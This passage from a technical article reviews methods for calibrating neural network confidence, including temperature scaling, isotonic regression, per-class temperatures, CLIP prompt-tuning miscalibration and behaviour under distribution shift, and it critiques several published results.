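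A more flexible correction can help when a network is under-confident at some confidence levels and over-confident at others. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function that maps each confidence to the accuracy observed at that level. In the example above, it would change 60% to 75% and 95% to 80%. Hekler and colleagues found that isotonic regression and a method based on smooth curves consistently beat temperature scaling on ImageNet, but temperature scaling was among the most reliable methods on their medical datasets. Flexible corrections need more data, and one of those medical datasets had only 780 images.

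If two groups of predictions have the same confidence but different accuracy, a correction based on confidence alone will adjust both groups identically. Correcting both requires other information about each prediction. *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation* (2026) describes several methods for graph networks that give each node its own temperature.

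Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, compare each case with similar held-out ones to separate answers that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. They calibrate the first group with isotonic regression and push the second towards the lowest possible confidence, which deliberately creates under-confidence. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%, so if 40% of the second group's answers are right, their confidence is about 30 points too low. That does little harm if a person would have checked all of those answers anyway.

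### A temperature for each class

Ao and colleagues' own correction gives each class a different temperature:

T_k = T × (1 + γ × s_k)

Here T is the ordinary fitted temperature, and s_k is the class's signed score, rescaled so the largest is 1. The researchers tune γ between −1 and 1. When γ is positive, under-confident classes get a lower temperature and over-confident ones a higher one. When γ is zero, the method is ordinary temperature scaling.

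The method had a lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling on nearly every network, but the size of the benefit is doubtful. For most of the ImageNet transformers, the improvement was less than one percentage point. The largest improvement was for EfficientNet, from 14.4% to 1.4%, but a better choice of T would have closed the gap that ordinary temperature scaling left there.

The published figures also contain errors. ECE can never be smaller than the size of the signed gap. After the correction, EfficientNet's class averages imply a gap of about −4.2 points, but its published ECE is below 4.2 points. The figures for ViT and Swin have the same problem.

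The class scores are a weak guide because they group cases by true label and are noisy. The half of the ImageNet images used for fitting has only about 25 per class, so if a class has an accuracy of 80%, chance alone would typically move the measured value by 8 points.

Giving each logit its own temperature also makes the result depend on the logits' absolute values. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the ordinary softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes the result when the logits are divided by different temperatures. Suppose two classes have logits of 2 and 1 and temperatures of 1 and 0.5. Dividing gives 2 for both, so the classes tie. Logits of 12 and 11 have the same original probabilities, but dividing gives 12 and 22, so the second class gets almost all the probability. Ao and colleagues report that accuracy stayed the same, so their temperatures probably differed much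 less than this.

Guo and colleagues had tried something similar, fitting a separate multiplier for each class directly. The multipliers came out nearly equal and usually worked no better than a single temperature. Most of their networks were over-confident, so separate multipliers might still help under-confident ones, but Ao and colleagues' results are not strong evidence that they do.

### Familiar and new classes in CLIP

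Separate corrections are easier to justify when the groups are known in advance. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a task by replacing the general words in its class descriptions, such as "a photo of a", with learned ones. It uses perhaps 16 images per class and leaves the network unchanged. Researchers tune on half of a dataset's classes, called the base classes, and test on both halves.

Wang, Li and Wei (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, explain how prompt tuning can cause over-confidence or under-confidence. A common method, CoOp, trains with cross-entropy, which pushes the representations of the class texts apart and raises confidence on all classes. Accuracy does not rise with confidence on new classes, so the network becomes over-confident on them. Another method, KgCoOp, keeps the text representations close to the originals,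 which holds confidence near its original level. Accuracy on the base classes still rises, from 69.5% to 82.3%, so the network becomes under-confident on them.

Their own method, DOR, leaves the base classes free to change and holds other words in place instead. These are dictionary nouns that are close in meaning to the base classes but not among them. These are the average ECEs over eleven datasets:

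| Method | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| CoOp | 3.1% | 14.6% |
| KgCoOp | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| CoOp with DOR | 2.7% | 6.5% |

Sharifdeen and colleagues found under-confidence on base classes and over-confidence on new ones in the same tuned networks. A temperature fitted on the base classes would therefore be below 1 and would worsen the over-confidence on the new classes. Their results for a third method, MaPLe, are consistent with this. With temperature scaling, the average ECE fell from 3.19% to 2.89% on base classes but rose from 5.76% to 7.28% on new ones. However, accuracy on the new classes also differs by 0.6 points, which temperature scaling cannot cause. The figures must therefore come from separately trained models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of temperature scaling.

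They propose two additions to the training loss. One rewards a large and consistent gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes, which counters under-confidence. The other keeps the average and spread of the representations of the class texts close to those of the original CLIP, which limits over-confidence on new classes. With MaPLe, using both additions gave an ECE of 2.78% on base classes and 4.23% on new classes.

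The gain over temperature scaling is tiny on base classes, so most of the benefit is on new classes. A simpler method gets much of that benefit without changing the training loss, by adjusting the temperature for each new class according to how much its name differs in meaning from the base class names. Its ECE on new classes was 4.61%.

### Why correcting familiar data can hurt on unfamiliar data

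Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of an under-confident ConvNeXt from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It reduced the ECE of ViT, which was over-confident, from 0.038 to 0.021. But on badly corrupted images, the same kind of correction made EVA's calibration worse, raising its ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest.

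Guo and colleagues assume that the data for fitting the temperature come from the same distribution as the data the network will meet in use. Suppose instead that a network is under-confident by g points on familiar data, and that a shift in the data moves it s points towards over-confidence. If the correction adds g points of confidence everywhere, the size of the error on shifted data is:

without correction: |s − g|

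with correction: s

The correction does harm once s is larger than g/2. ConvNeXt was under-confident by about 9.4 points, so its threshold would be about 4.7 points. The new photographs in ImageNet-V2 moved the newer networks by roughly 2 to 4 points, and the correction still helped ConvNeXt there. It made ConvNeXt's calibration worse on the much harder ImageNet-A, and it made EVA's worse even on ImageNet-V2.

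Correcting an over-confident network does not involve this trade-off. If the network starts g points over-confident, its error after the shift is g + s without correction and s with it, so the correction always helps. It improved both ResNet and ViT on both sets of new photographs. Raising confidence therefore carries a risk that lowering it does not, at least when the data become harder. If the data became easier, lowering confidence would carry the risk instead.

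One response is to correct only part of the under-confidence. A team that expects shifts of up to 6 points could leave the network 3 points under-confident on familiar data, which would keep the error within 3 points in either direction. The system would still defer some familiar cases unnecessarily. Where possible, it is better to fit the temperature on data from the conditions in which the network will be used.

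Even after recalibration made some of the newer networks worse, their ECE under severe shifts was still lower than that of the older networks, so these results don't make them a poor choice for difficult conditions. Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with a simple correction such as temperature scaling.

### Is it better to train an over-confident network and correct it later?

Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), argue that methods that reduce over-confidence during training leave a network harder to calibrate afterwards. They trained a 32-layer ResNet in several ways, choosing the strength of each method to give the lowest ECE on the test data:

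| Dataset and training | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 6.43% | 0.95% | 2.51 |
| CIFAR-10, label smoothing | 2.72% | 2.54% | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, focal loss | 3.00% | 1.39% | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 19.53% | 1.35% | 2.19 |
| CIFAR-100, label smoothing | 2.27% | 1.37% | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-100, focal loss | 2.34% | 2.14% | 0.97 |

Ordinary training had the worst ECE before temperature scaling and, with one exception, the best afterwards, although on CIFAR-100 it was only negligibly better than label smoothing. The exception was one case on 20 Newsgroups, a set of text messages, where ECE after scaling was 3.11% with ordinary training and 2.71% with a penalty on large logits.

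Their explanation is that these methods erase information about how hard each example is. They recorded when the network learned each training image for good, and treated images it learned late as hard. With ordinary training, the largest logits varied widely, partly reflecting how hard the images were. Label smoothing squeezed the logits into a narrow range where easy and hard images looked much the same, and changing the temperature cannot restore the lost distinction.

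They then tried the opposite of focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the network is already confident about. It usually made over-confidence worse before temperature scaling. After scaling, it gave a lower ECE than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on the other two datasets.

The argument is about lost information, and under-confidence alone loses none. Halving all of a calibrated network's logits makes the network under-confident, and a temperature of 0.5 reverses the change exactly. The ConvNeXt result confirms that a strongly under-confident network can be easy to correct, since its ECE ended up lower than ViT's. But ConvNeXt and ViT differ in many ways, so ConvNeXt's training may still have done damage. Testing this would require training the same network with and without the methods that lower confidence.

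The survey by Ao and colleagues fits the argument better. After temperature scaling, their four over-confident ImageNet networks had an ECE of 0.9% to 1.8%, while the clearly under-confident ones, excluding EfficientNet, had 2.1% to 8.9%. These networks also differ in design and accuracy, so the pattern is only suggestive.

*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) confirmed that networks trained with mixup, which uses blended images, can be worse calibrated after temperature scaling than ordinary networks. But *RegMixup* (2022) found that its method, which trains on both blended and unblended images, produced better-calibrated networks on CIFAR after temperature scaling than either ordinary training or standard mixup. Lowering confidence during training therefore does not always make later calibration worse.

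Chidambaram and Ge (2023) show in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* that ordinary training can also lose the necessary information. They prove that when classes overlap, so that some inputs could belong to more than one class, temperature scaling works less well as the overlap grows and, with many classes, becomes no better than random. A modified form of mixup can still give reasonably good calibration. In experiments on images with partly corrupted labels, mixup clearly beat ordinary training.

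Suppose half of the inputs are clear and half are ambiguous between two classes. A network that has memorised its training labels gives every input 99% confidence, but is right on all of the clear inputs and only half of the ambiguous ones. The best single temperature lowers every confidence to 75%. This calibrates the network on average, but leaves it under-confident by 25 points on the clear inputs and over-confident by 25 points on the ambiguous ones.

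Wang, Feng and Zhang left distribution shift for future work, but it may matter more than the small differences in their table. Once a correction has removed the average gap on familiar data, whether the network was originally over- or under-confident matters much less than how far a shift then moves its confidence. In the tests by Hekler and colleagues, the newer, under-confident networks moved less towards over-confidence than the older ones. This is a reason not to prefer an over-confident network just because it is easier to correct on familiar data.
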